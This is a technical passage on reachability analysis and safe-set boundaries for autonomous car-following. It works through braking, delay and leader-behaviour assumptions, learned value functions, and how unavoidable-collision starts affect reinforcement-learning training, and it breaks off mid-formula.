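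In the simulations, the controller never crashed, but it followed far more closely than the human driver. It stayed about five metres behind the leader in a low-speed run and kept only a short gap at high speed. The value function allows this because it treats any gap above zero as a success. The model also accounts for the car's slow response but not for any delay in noticing what the leader does.

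They then redefined failure as a gap shorter than the distance the follower covers in 0.4 seconds, which is 12 metres at 30 m/s. FollowerStopper was not safe by this standard. They added a distance proportional to speed to each zone boundary, and the safe set of the modified controller again contained all the recorded driving.

Chou and colleagues took the 0.4 seconds from the shortest time gap in the recordings, so every recorded moment necessarily met the new standard at that instant. The analysis adds that the modified controller could have kept meeting it. They conclude that the modified controller is theoretically as safe as a human driver, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the recordings show which states one driver reached, not how often people crash.

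### Which way to err

A computer can store the value function for only a limited number of states, and has to round the states in between. Suppose it stores gaps only in multiples of 5 metres in the stopped-car example. At 15 m/s, the exact boundary is 22.5 metres. A follower that starts 20 metres back and brakes fully is 7.5 metres back after one second, travelling at 10 m/s. If the program rounds this gap up to 10 metres, and rounds up again after the next second, the calculation shows the follower stopping in time, when it would actually hit the stopped car at 5 m/s. Rounding down instead makes a follower that starts 25 metres back appear to crash, although it would stop with 2.5 metres to spare.

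Rounding can still give reliable answers if it is always in the same direction. A crash is unavoidable if it happens even with every value rounded in the follower's favour, and a state is safe if the follower avoids a crash even with every value rounded against it. At 15 m/s, rounding up proves that a crash is unavoidable at gaps of up to 15 metres, and rounding down proves that it is avoidable at gaps of 35 metres or more. The stored gaps of 20, 25 and 30 metres remain undecided without a finer grid.

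Both proven sets are inner approximations, meaning that each lies inside the true set and is smaller than it. An outer approximation contains the true set and possibly other states, so using one could label unsafe starting states as safe, or preventable crashes as unavoidable. Each set should therefore err towards being too small, even though this leaves a band of undecided states between them.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that standard grid algorithms for viability kernels guarantee the right answer only as the grid spacing approaches zero. On an actual grid, the computed kernel may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true kernel, and it may include unsafe states. The paper's own method over-approximates the unsafe set however coarse the grid is.

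Testing only a selection of manoeuvres can label too many states as inevitable collisions, because another manoeuvre might have worked even if all the tested ones fail. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) uses sets of reachable states to avoid this limitation of earlier methods.

*Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations of the inevitable collision states were either too conservative or gave no proper guarantee. Its algorithm also handles moving obstacles, but achieves safety for unlimited time in only two special cases. Kabra and colleagues avoid grids by describing the winning states with formulas. These formulas can cover only states that the program has determined to be winning, so they may omit some winning states but cannot include states that aren't winning.

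### What grids and exact methods cannot do

A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Jang and Xiao (2026) say in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that grid solvers take tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a problem with three variables but cannot handle more than about six.

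Car-following needs only two or three variables, so a grid is practical. A lag in the brakes adds another variable, and each further car in the lane adds at least two, its position and speed. If the follower can steer, the state must also include its sideways position and heading.

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a controller changes from cruising to emergency braking. Some hybrid systems can simulate any computer program, so a general method for deciding whether a hybrid system will ever reach a crash would also have to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that in every case. Reachability for general hybrid systems is therefore undecidable, and the backward calculation may keep adding states forever.

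The braking problem is much simpler because, at constant acceleration, the distances are quadratic functions of time, and algorithms can settle any question about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. For systems that repeat a loop of decisions, Kabra and colleagues' program proposes an invariant, a condition that each pass through the loop preserves, and then rigorously checks it. The method still depends on finding a suitable invariant.

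### Learned value functions

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Training requires no solved examples. The program picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. Training starts at the end of the period, where V is known to equal the present gap, and gradually extends to earlier times. Without this known end point, the network could satisfy the equation by giving every state the same very low value.

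DeepReach handled a collision problem for three vehicles with nine state variables. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a related method on problems with 2 to 50 variables. For the smallest problem, the volume of the learned unsafe set was within 0.11% of the grid solution's. That figure doesn't show which side of the boundary the errors fell on.

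A network can also learn V from recorded or simulated driving, without equations for how the vehicle moves. The obvious rule sets V to whichever is smaller, the present gap or the best V available at the next step. The same very low value everywhere would satisfy this rule too. Fisac and colleagues proposed a discounted version in 2019, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control*, apply it to a real car. Written in terms of gaps, it is

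V(s) = (1 − γ) gap(s) + γ min{gap(s), best V(s′)}

where s is the present state, s′ is the next one and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The first term keeps pulling V towards the actual gaps, so a false low value cannot last. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true value function.

With a smaller γ, the rule overestimates safety. In the stopped-car example, a follower at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 metres has a true value of −2.5 metres. The discounted rule with γ = 0.9 gives about +0.85 metres, which would classify the state as safe. With γ = 0.99, it gives about −2.15 metres, which has the correct sign.

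Zhao and colleagues wanted their system to take over from a human driver only when a collision was close to becoming unavoidable. Their state has six variables, including the car's heading and how fast it is turning. Four drivers recorded just over 300 attempts to avoid obstacles, which data augmentation expanded to 31 million samples. The training gives extra weight to the better outcomes, so V reflects good driving more than average driving. But if no driver tried the manoeuvre that would have worked, the recordings don't contain it. The learned set is therefore an estimate of where collisions become unavoidable, and a collision may still be avoidable from a state inside it.

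A network penalised equally for overestimating and underestimating V can also classify unsafe states as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (*ConDR*, 2026) and Jang and Xiao both train networks to approach V from below. A function that stays below V in this way, called a subsolution, must never exceed the present gap, and in every state it classifies as safe, some action must keep its value from falling.

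An overly optimistic estimate of V fails this condition, as the stopped-car example shows. Suppose the brakes achieve 5 m/s², but the estimate is based on 4. The estimated stopping distance is then v²/8, which shrinks by 1.25v metres per second under full braking. The gap shrinks by only v metres per second, so the estimate of V rises and meets the condition. This estimate is cautious, since it requires a gap of 50 metres at 20 m/s when 40 is enough. An estimate based on 6 m/s² requires only 33.3 metres. Its stopping distance shrinks by 0.83v metres per second, more slowly than the gap, so the estimate of V falls even under full braking and fails the condition.

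Jang and Xiao also prove that training a network to satisfy the equation exactly can be misleading. If nothing disturbs the system, a function that satisfies the equation almost everywhere and has the right final values equals or exceeds V. Such a function can have creases, where it bends sharply and the equation does not apply. Real networks do not fit the equation exactly, and they both overestimate and underestimate V. Givens and colleagues found that DeepReach overestimated V in about a third of the states in one problem and about half in another.

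Those problems involve an aircraft that tries to avoid a pursuer. One version has three state variables and the other has six. Givens and colleagues could solve both accurately, so they could count the errors and start test flights only from states they knew were safe. In the tests, control switched to the learned V whenever its value fell to zero or below. The pursuer either turned straight towards the aircraft or followed a learned strategy for causing a collision.

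| Variables and method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Collisions, direct pursuit | Collisions, learned pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 3, ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 6, DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| 6, ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% | 2.1% | 7.8% |

ConDR wrongly rejected a few more safe states and had fewer collisions, but in the six-variable problem with learned pursuit, it still crashed from 7.8% of starts known to be safe. The low error rates in the table are averages over all states, while a system that waits until V reaches zero intervenes at the boundary, where even a small error can make it act too late.

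Retraining a network on its worst mistakes can reduce them further. Jang and Xiao search for states that violate the subsolution condition and retrain on them. In their tests on a simulated car, almost no runs ended in a collision. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, likewise find states that a trained network wrongly classifies as safe and retrain it on them. Their system completed real autonomous racing experiments without violating a safety constraint.

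When there is no exact solution to compare against, Givens and colleagues estimate the size of the errors from 200,000 random samples and move the boundary to allow for them. Their bound covers 99% of the sampled range with 99.9% confidence, but the remaining 1% may lie along the boundary. If a test starts there and ends in a crash, the learned V cannot be used to tell whether the controller was at fault. With two cars in one lane, a formula or a carefully rounded grid can show whether the crash was avoidable for all but a narrow band of starting states.

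## How assumptions about brakes, delay and the car ahead move the boundary

A formula or a carefully rounded grid gives the right boundary only if its assumptions about the brakes, the delay and the leader are right. In the example of a follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, with both cars braking at 8 m/s² without delay, the guaranteed-safe set begins at 31.25 metres, so a 40-metre gap is safe. Changing any one of these assumptions can put that gap outside the set.

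| Assumption | Guaranteed safe above | Crash unavoidable below, if the leader holds its speed | Outcome from 40 m if the leader brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² at once | 31.25 m | 6.25 m | Gap shrinks to 8.75 m |
| The follower's brakes act after 0.5 s | 46.25 m | 11.25 m | Crash at a speed difference of 10 m/s |
| The follower can brake at only 6 m/s² | 50 m | 8.33 m | Crash at a speed difference of 11 m/s |
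| A slippery road limits both cars to 4 m/s² | 62.5 m | 12.5 m | Crash at a speed difference of 10 m/s |

During a half-second delay, the follower travels 15 metres before it starts braking, which adds 15 metres to the gap it needs if the leader brakes. If the leader holds its speed, the delay adds only 5 metres, because the follower is closing at 10 metres a second. Weaker brakes lengthen the follower's stopping distance from 56.25 to 75 metres, while the leader still stops in 25. On the slippery road, both stopping distances double, and so does the difference between them. If only the follower is on the slippery stretch, it needs a gap of 87.5 metres.

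Whether a crash is unavoidable depends partly on how long the brakes take to respond, because that delay affects any controller driving the car. It does not depend on how long a particular program takes to detect that the car ahead is braking, since a faster program might have prevented the crash.

Braking force also builds up gradually. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, calculate the stopping distance of a car whose braking grows at a steady rate j until it reaches its full value b, after T = b/j seconds. If the car was neither braking nor accelerating beforehand, the distance is

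vT − jT³/6 + (v − ½jT²)²/2b

The first two terms give the distance covered while the braking builds up, and the last gives the distance covered under full braking. If the build-up to 8 m/s² takes half a second, a car at 30 m/s stops in 63.7 metres instead of 56.25, and the boundary in the example moves to 38.7 metres. A gradual build-up therefore adds about half as much stopping distance as a pure delay of the same length. For driver assistance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose deliberately braking early and gradually, so that a false alarm wouldn't jolt the driver or surprise the car behind.

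### Where the values come from

Friction between tyre and road limits braking to μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². *VLM-CASE* (2026), which uses an AI model that interprets images to adapt a car's safe distances to its surroundings, takes the lower of this limit and the mechanical limit of the brakes. A coefficient of 0.8 allows 7.8 m/s². Researchers at Tsinghua University used a test surface with a coefficient of about 0.3 for emergency manoeuvres, which would limit braking to 2.9 m/s². If both cars in the example were on such a surface, the guaranteed-safe set would begin at 85 metres.

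Most published values for braking and delay are assumptions, not measurements. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) analyses recorded traffic on German motorways with a response time of 0.6 seconds, follower braking of 6 m/s² and leader braking of up to 8 m/s². The researchers chose 6 m/s² so that the resulting distances would roughly match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour.

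*SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the movements of other road users, assumes a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on motorways. At 30 m/s, an extra 0.2 seconds of reaction time adds six metres to the distance travelled before braking. *SafeCast* infers braking limits from how the surrounding vehicles have been moving, since these limits vary with the road surface, the weather and the vehicle's mass. However, drivers may be able to brake much harder than they did in the recorded movements.

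The delay to assume also depends on how the software runs. A controller that acts only at fixed intervals can add a delay of up to one interval, and sending data to a remote computer adds transmission time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) considers driving services that run on computers outside the car, and uses a safety distance that includes the response time. At 30 m/s, each extra tenth of a second lengthens the required gap by three metres.

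### How hard the leader might brake

The designer can test the follower's brakes and delay but does not control the leader's behaviour. The next table keeps the follower's braking at 8 m/s² with no delay and varies only the hardest braking the leader might use.

| Hardest leader braking | Gap needed in the example |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 m |
| 2 m/s² | 8.33 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22.9 m |
| 8 m/s² | 31.25 m |
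| Unlimited (the leader stops dead) | 56.25 m |

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that if the car ahead is assumed to have unlimited braking, the follower has to treat it as if it were standing still, which rules out normal traffic. Even this precaution would not prevent every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it.

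A less extreme worst case uses the hardest braking that a real leader could achieve. The guarantee still holds for any driver ahead, but it forbids gaps that people use every day, as Laughter's recordings from Nanjing showed. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied the three-second rule to traffic recorded in the United States and found that drivers fell short of the recommended distance by around 10% on average. At 30 m/s, though, that distance is 90 metres, almost three times the gap needed in the example.

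A short gap can be unsafe even if drivers use it every day. UDV, the German insurers' accident research group, conducted the study *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* partly because accidents caused by insufficient distance had increased.

### Predicting the leader

Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, kept reachability analysis but assumed a narrower range of actions for the other car. They used a prediction program trained on recorded traffic and sorted the predicted movements into six driving modes, including steady driving, slowing down and turning left. Each mode has its own range of accelerations and turning rates. For each mode, they calculated the states from which the other car could force a collision. They also calculated a larger set for a driver who might do anything physically possible.

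Each calculation takes hours, so all of them were run in advance. On the road, the program predicts the other car's path, looks up the set for the matching mode, and takes over from the normal controller when the state enters that set.

Li and colleagues simulated three test cases at a junction and three at a roundabout. The two cars came within half a metre of each other 32 times without a safety controller, twice with the prediction-based one and once with the worst-case one. In five of the six cases, the prediction-based controller pushed the car less far off its planned path than the worst-case one did. However, the other car always did what the program had predicted, so the tests don't show what happens when a prediction is wrong.

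In the car-following example, if the program predicts that the leader will brake at no more than 2 m/s², the boundary falls from 31.25 to 8.33 metres, so a follower 10 metres back counts as safe. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide after one second at a speed difference of 10 m/s, even if the follower brakes fully from the same moment.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only probabilistic. They calculate the probability of safety by multiplying the probability of the predicted path by the probability that the path belongs to the chosen mode. If both are 95%, the result is about 90%. This figure is only as reliable as the predictor's confidence estimates. It helps avoid needless interventions, but it can't replace a worst-case boundary in a proof.

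### Agreeing on reasonable limits

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses limits that the makers of self-driving cars and regulators would agree on. Its starting point is the legal duty of care, under which a driver must be ready for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything imaginable. The required gap is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and leader, and ρ is the follower's response time. The formula allows the follower to accelerate at up to a during that time, and then requires it to brake at b or harder. The leader's braking may reach c but not exceed it.

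With the values that *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses for German motorways, including a possible acceleration of 5 m/s², the example requires a gap of 84.7 metres. Almost 17 of those metres allow for the possibility that the follower might speed up before it brakes. When both cars drive at 100 km/h, the same values give 48 metres, close to the 50 metres given by the German rule of thumb. In the example, the rule gives only 54 metres because it does not account for the leader's lower speed.

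The formula uses the follower's guaranteed braking rate, which may be lower than its maximum. Suppose the guaranteed rate is 6 m/s² and the maximum is 8 m/s². With the same 0.6-second delay and no acceleration, the follower can avoid a crash from any gap above 49.25 metres if the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². The model classes gaps between 49.25 and 84.7 metres as dangerous, although they are in this follower's guaranteed-safe set.

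*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proves that a follower will never hit its leader from behind if it starts at a safe distance and responds as required whenever the distance becomes too short, and if the leader keeps within the limit c. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds formal proofs that the safety conditions are optimal. Such proofs take the braking values and response time as given, so they can't show that these are realistic.

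Supporters argue that people already drive on such assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says, for example, that drivers don't expect the car ahead to brake as hard as a race car. Self-driving cars that allowed for such braking would hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* therefore says regulators should set the values, which could differ for robotic and human drivers and for wet or icy roads. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, in the documentation for a software version of the model, calls its values "only suggestions and open for discussion".

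The agreed limit does not protect against a leader that exceeds it. If the leader in the example hits an obstacle and stops dead while the follower is 40 metres behind, the follower will hit the leader at 16 m/s even with instant full braking. Under the model, the follower would not be responsible. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) adds rules based on this model to a learned motorway controller and also describes the guarantee as one about responsibility. But whether a starting state permits a crash-free drive does not depend on who would be responsible for a crash.

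### Steering around the leader

All these boundaries are for a follower that can only brake. If the next lane is empty, swerving can prevent a crash from some states where braking can't.

Suppose the follower has to move two metres sideways to clear the leader, and its tyres can accelerate it sideways at 8 m/s² from the first instant. The swerve then takes √(2 × 2/8), or 0.71 seconds. If the car ahead is stationary, a follower at 30 m/s needs 21 metres to swerve and 56.25 metres to stop. Swerving distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with its square, so below about 11 m/s the follower needs less distance to brake than to swerve.

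Whether steering helps also depends on what the leader does. If the leader holds 20 m/s, the follower needs a gap of about seven metres to swerve and only 6.25 metres to brake, so steering doesn't help. If the leader brakes fully, the follower needs about nine metres to swerve but 31.25 metres to brake. With a 20-metre gap in this second case, the follower would crash under full braking but could swerve clear of the leader with about 11 metres to spare.

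This is the best that steering could do. Real steering takes time to build up. After 0.71 seconds the car is also moving sideways at almost 6 m/s, and it travels another two metres sideways before it stops drifting, so the whole shift is about as wide as a motorway lane. The tyres must also share their grip between braking and turning. Using 60% of the grip for braking leaves 80% for turning, and full braking leaves none.

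Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, trained a value function on recordings of five professional drivers, who made more than 300 attempts to avoid a stationary obstacle on the Tsinghua test surface. The value function treats both a collision and a loss of stability as failure. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, the unsafe region in front of the obstacle grew longer as the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s.

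They then trained a steering controller in simulation, with a penalty for entering the learned unsafe region. In every run, the controller avoided the obstacle and reached a point beyond it without leaving the road or turning too far off course. A controller with a penalty based only on the current distance and stability also avoided every collision, but it completed the whole manoeuvre in only 70% of runs.

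Jiang and colleagues also ran the first controller in a real car at about 15 m/s. Braking to a stop from that speed on that surface takes 38 metres. In the simulated version, the obstacle's centre is at the 40-metre mark and both vehicles count as five metres long, so a car starting at zero would have only 35 metres to stop. The real car steered past the obstacle with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner. The published comparison covers only one case, and the safe set is again a learned estimate.

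### States that only look safe

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) measured how many states look safe on a map but are not. They sampled 12,000 states of a simulated small-scale race car around an obstacle, varying heading, speed, sideways slip and rate of turn. From each state, they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres: 18 combinations of three braking levels and six ways of steering, plus four swerves at full throttle. They labelled a state safe if at least one manoeuvre kept the car clear of the obstacle for 1.5 seconds.

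A collision was already unavoidable in 2.60% of the states in which the car was not touching the obstacle. The share was 0.34% below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s. These percentages depend on how the researchers sampled the states and on the car they simulated, so they should not be applied to road traffic.

With one escape manoeuvre, 6.53% of the apparently safe states counted as committed. With eighteen, the share fell to 2.61%, and further manoeuvres lowered it only to 2.60%. Testing a single manoeuvre would therefore have ruled out more than twice as many states as necessary. An untested manoeuvre might still save some of the remaining states.

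Vamsi and colleagues used these labels to train a filter that corrects a planner's commands. In 200 races at 4 m/s, the car hit something or left the track 12 times with the planner alone and never with the filter. When they instead calculated the filter's safety boundary from a simpler vehicle model, which ignores tyre grip limits and motor lag, the car failed in 70 of the 200 races, much worse than with no filter. The learned filter also failed at 6 m/s, when the front tyres ran out of grip and it steered the car into the wall.

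### Measurement error and the price of a margin

A controller relies on its sensors for the gap and the leader's speed. An error of one metre in the measured gap changes the calculated safety margin by one metre. Errors in speed can matter more. In the basic example, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated required gap about 2.5 metres too short.

Suppose the sensors measure a leader speed of 20 m/s, with errors of up to 1 m/s in the speed and one metre in the gap. The leader might be travelling at 19 m/s, which requires a gap of 33.7 metres, and the true gap might be a metre shorter than measured. A guarantee therefore needs a measured gap of at least 34.7 metres. To claim that a crash is unavoidable behind a steady leader, we must assume the errors favour the follower, as with rounding on a grid. The leader might be travelling at 21 m/s, where the boundary is 5.1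 metres, and the true gap might be a metre longer than measured, so the measured gap must be below 4.1 metres.

*VLM-CASE* makes the margin depend on how well the car can see. It adds

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

to the following distance, where o runs from 0 for no visibility to 1 for perfect visibility, and d₀ and τ set the size of the margin. The exponent α is at most 1. With d₀ at 2 metres, τ at 0.5 seconds and α at 0.5, for example, a fall in visibility from 1 to 0.8 adds 7.6 metres at 30 m/s. With α at 1 it adds only 3.4 metres. A low exponent therefore makes the car much more cautious as soon as visibility starts to fall. The margin covers uncertainty about where hazards are. It does not correct a wrong report of the road surface, which would enter the formula through the braking term instead.

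Longer gaps leave room for fewer cars. If five-metre cars all drive at 30 m/s and keep the 53.4 metres that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires with the German values, about 1,850 cars an hour can pass in one lane. Adding ten metres to every gap lowers this by 15%, to about 1,580. At 10 m/s the required gap is only 14.7 metres, and the same ten metres would cut the flow by a third. A margin that grows with speed therefore reduces flow less in slow traffic than a fixed one.

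Automated cars don't necessarily follow at longer distances than people do. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) fitted a car-following model to recordings of human-driven and automated cars and simulated different mixtures of the two. The automated cars lowered the flow at low speeds but raised it at medium and high speeds. In most of the conditions tested, they were also more likely to amplify slow changes in speed, which can grow into waves of congestion as they pass from car to car. The effect of following distance on traffic therefore can't be judged from capacity at a steady speed alone.

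Other drivers may also move into the gap that a cautious car leaves in front of it. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) estimates that cut-ins in front of automated cars reduce a road's capacity by about 1% if each disturbance lasts 5 seconds and about 9% if each lasts 25 seconds.

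## Removing unavoidable-collision states from training

Random resets can produce many starts where no controller could avoid a crash. *An online evolving framework for advancing reinforcement-learning based automated vehicle control* uses gaps of up to 100 metres and speeds of up to 32 m/s, with braking limited to 2 m/s². If all gaps and speeds are equally likely and the leader holds its speed, the braking formula gives an unavoidable crash in about 18% of starts. The follower cannot learn to avoid those crashes, but the episodes still change its policy.

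### What an unavoidable crash teaches

Suppose a follower travelling at 30 m/s is 40 metres from a stopped car and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 56.25 metres to stop, so even under full braking it hits the car at 16 m/s, with 29% of the kinetic energy it would have had without braking. A reward function that subtracts a fixed amount for any collision penalises the crashes with and without braking equally, so the smaller terms in the reward determine which action scores higher.

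The table shows this calculation with reward settings like those of Kresse and colleagues: up to 10 points for each tenth of a second of gentle driving, a 2,000-point penalty for a collision, and a discount factor of 0.99. The calculation assumes that full braking earns no points for gentleness.

| | No braking | Full braking |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the crash | 1.3 s | 1.7 s |
| Impact speed | 30 m/s | 16 m/s |
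| Points for gentle driving | 122 | 0 |
| Discounted crash penalty | −1,755 | −1,686 |
| Total | −1,633 | −1,686 |

Braking delays the crash, and discounting makes the penalty for the later crash 69 points smaller. Gentle driving is worth 122 points, so the follower scores higher by hitting the stopped car at full speed than by braking.

Which action scores better depends on the gap and the discount factor. At a gap of about 50 metres, full braking and not braking earn the same total reward. Beyond that, full braking scores better because it delays the crash for longer. With a discount factor of 0.999, delay is worth much less, and not braking scores better at every gap up to the boundary at 56.25 metres. A follower trained with that discount factor should brake almost fully from 57 metres but hardly at all from 56.

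A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, so it may not reproduce such a sudden change. If it outputs something in between, the follower will brake too gently just outside the boundary, where a crash is still avoidable. From 58 metres, the follower needs to brake at about 7.8 m/s² to stop in time. If it brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it hits the car at 21 m/s. Training on starts where a crash is unavoidable might therefore cause crashes from starts where the follower could have stopped in time.

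This effect is calculated, not measured, and is likely to be smaller in practice. Proximal policy optimization compares each outcome with the expected one, so once a crash is expected from a given state, another crash there changes the policy little. Episodes that start in unavoidable-collision states are also short. If they last 15 steps and the others last 300, then 18% of the episodes supply only about 1% of the steps.

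Unavoidable crashes cause more trouble for training methods that set a limit on the crash rate. Many of these methods multiply the crash penalty by a weight and raise the weight while the crash rate is over the limit. If the limit is 10% and a crash is unavoidable in 18% of starts, the weight will never stop rising. Eventually the reward for driving well has little effect on training, and the follower may learn to stay as far back as it can.

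Ma and colleagues write that continuing to optimize for such starts "will damage the performance", but they do not measure the damage.

### Removing starts by a rule

Ishihara would have had to remove unavoidable-collision starts even if they did no harm. His method infers the reward from demonstrations and needs a successful demonstration for every training problem, which nobody can provide for these starts. His training also stops early only when the controller has solved every problem, so a single impossible problem would make each run continue to its limit of 500 rounds.

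His rule cuts 625 problems to 580 by removing starts from three pairs of speeds. It removes all five gaps for the one pair in which the follower is 70 km/h faster than the leader, and the 10 and 30 metre gaps for the two pairs in which the follower is 50 km/h faster. That makes nine combinations of speeds and gap, each with five target ranges, or 45 problems.

Because the leader holds its speed, the braking formula can be used to check the rule. With brakes of 8 m/s², a follower travelling 70 km/h faster than the leader needs a gap of 23.6 metres to avoid a crash, and one travelling 50 km/h faster needs 12.1 metres. Only the starts at 10 metres are therefore unavoidable-collision states, and they account for 15 of the 45 removed problems.

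Ishihara's simulated car has much weaker brakes, however. It can slow by at most 10 km/h per second, or 2.8 m/s², so the two distances grow to 68 and 34.7 metres. By this calculation, a crash is unavoidable in 35 of the removed problems and 15 of the ones he kept. In those 15, the follower is 30 km/h faster and starts 10 metres back, but it needs 12.5 metres to avoid a crash. Yet he completed a successful run by hand for all 15.

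The likely explanation is the simulator's one-second time step. Suppose the simulator first lowers the follower's speed each second, then moves the car at the new speed for the whole second. A follower that starts 30 km/h faster closes the gap at 20 km/h for one second, at 10 km/h for the next, and then stops closing it. It gains only 8.3 metres, so it stays clear of the leader.

| How the cars brake and move | Crash unavoidable among the 45 removed | Crash unavoidable among the 580 kept |
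|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s², continuous motion | 15 | 0 |
| 2.8 m/s², continuous motion | 35 | 15 |
| 2.8 m/s², one-second steps at the new speed | 25 | 0 |

Only the last row fits both the brakes and the demonstrations. If it is right, the rule discarded 20 problems that a controller could have solved. This is consistent with Ishihara's description of the rule as removing collisions that are either theoretically unavoidable or hard to prevent. The boundary has to come from the simulator in which the controller trains, including its time step, because a formula for continuous motion would have removed 15 problems that Ishihara had solved himself.

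Leaving out hard starts also affects the test results. Ishihara tested the controllers from 20 training runs on 722 new problems, and none of them crashed. He suggests that this is partly because the follower was never faster than the leader by 50 km/h or more. In fact, it was never more than 25 km/h faster, and every gap was over three times what the braking formula requires with the simulated car's own brakes.

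### Staying inside a controlled invariant set

A calculated set of safe states can replace the hand-written rule. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, tried this on a simulated chemical reactor. The controller sets the coolant temperature and has to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 kelvin and the reactant concentration within its limits. Bo and colleagues first calculated the largest controlled invariant set. From any state outside this set, the reactor will eventually break a limit whatever the controller does.

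They used the set in three ways:

- Every training episode started inside it.
- The controller earned 10,000 points for each step that ended inside the set and lost 1,000 for each step that ended outside.
- Whenever an action took the reactor out of the set, the program put it back in its previous state, and the controller tried again.

For comparison, Bo and colleagues trained other controllers using the limits on temperature and concentration instead of the set. These controllers could start anywhere within the limits, and lost points or returned to the previous state only when they broke one. The team then tested both groups from the same 10,000 starting states and counted an episode as a failure if the reactor left the set.

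| Training episodes | Failures, trained without the set | Failures, trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| 20,000 | 25.8% | 8.3% |
| 30,000 | 19.8% | 6.6% |
| 40,000 | 16.6% | 5.5% |
| 50,000 | 14.6% | 4.8% |

Training with the set for 10,000 episodes produced a better controller than training without it for 50,000. But the experiment changed the starting states, the reward and the reset together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the starting states.

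The other two changes could account for much of it. A follower travelling at 30 m/s, 57 metres from a stopped car, can stop with less than a metre to spare if it brakes fully at 8 m/s². If it chooses an action every tenth of a second, it has to brake at about 6 m/s² or more in the next step to keep a crash avoidable. In ordinary training, a follower that coasts instead crashes almost two seconds later, and the algorithm has to determine which of about 19 actions caused the crash. With the set, the follower is penalised as soon as it coasts, and the reset lets it try again from the same 57 metres until it brakes hard enough.

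The reset may also have hindered the controllers trained without the set. If one started in a state from which it was bound to break a limit, the program put it back just inside that limit each time it broke the limit, so it could spend much of the 200-step episode in a situation it could not escape. A crash in a driving simulator normally ends the episode, so such starts would take up less of the training.

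Starting inside the set did not make the controllers reliable. After 10,000 episodes, the failure rate averaged 8.4% over 20 training runs and ranged from 0.02% to 13.9%. Bo and colleagues therefore add a shield during operation that checks each action before the reactor carries it out.

Controllers trained this way can also become too cautious. When Bo and colleagues added an economic goal, the best steady operating point was 354.98 kelvin, just below the upper limit, but the controllers settled far from it. Bo and colleagues suggest that the penalty for leaving the set made the risk outweigh the gain. A follower trained the same way might keep a much longer gap than it needs.

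To apply the method to car-following, the designer has to choose which set to use. The reactor model had no unpredictable driver, so failure was unavoidable from every state outside the largest set. Behind a leader that may brake at any time, the matching set is the guaranteed-safe set. A follower outside it can often brake its way back in, as in the earlier example with a 20-metre gap, but it would never practise this if the program always returned it to the set. To remove only the starts from which a crash is unavoidable, the designer has to calculate the boundary for the leader motion that the simulator will produce.

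### Keeping the states but changing the objective

Instead of removing these starts, a designer can keep them and change what the controller learns from them. Ma and colleagues' method, Feasible Actor-Critic, applies its safety requirement only to the feasible starting set, which contains the permitted starts from which some policy can meet the cost limit. The difficulty is that nobody knows this set before training. The method gets round this by giving each starting state s its own weight λ(s), which a second neural network learns. The policy tries to minimize the average over all starts of

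−R(s) + λ(s)(C(s) − m)

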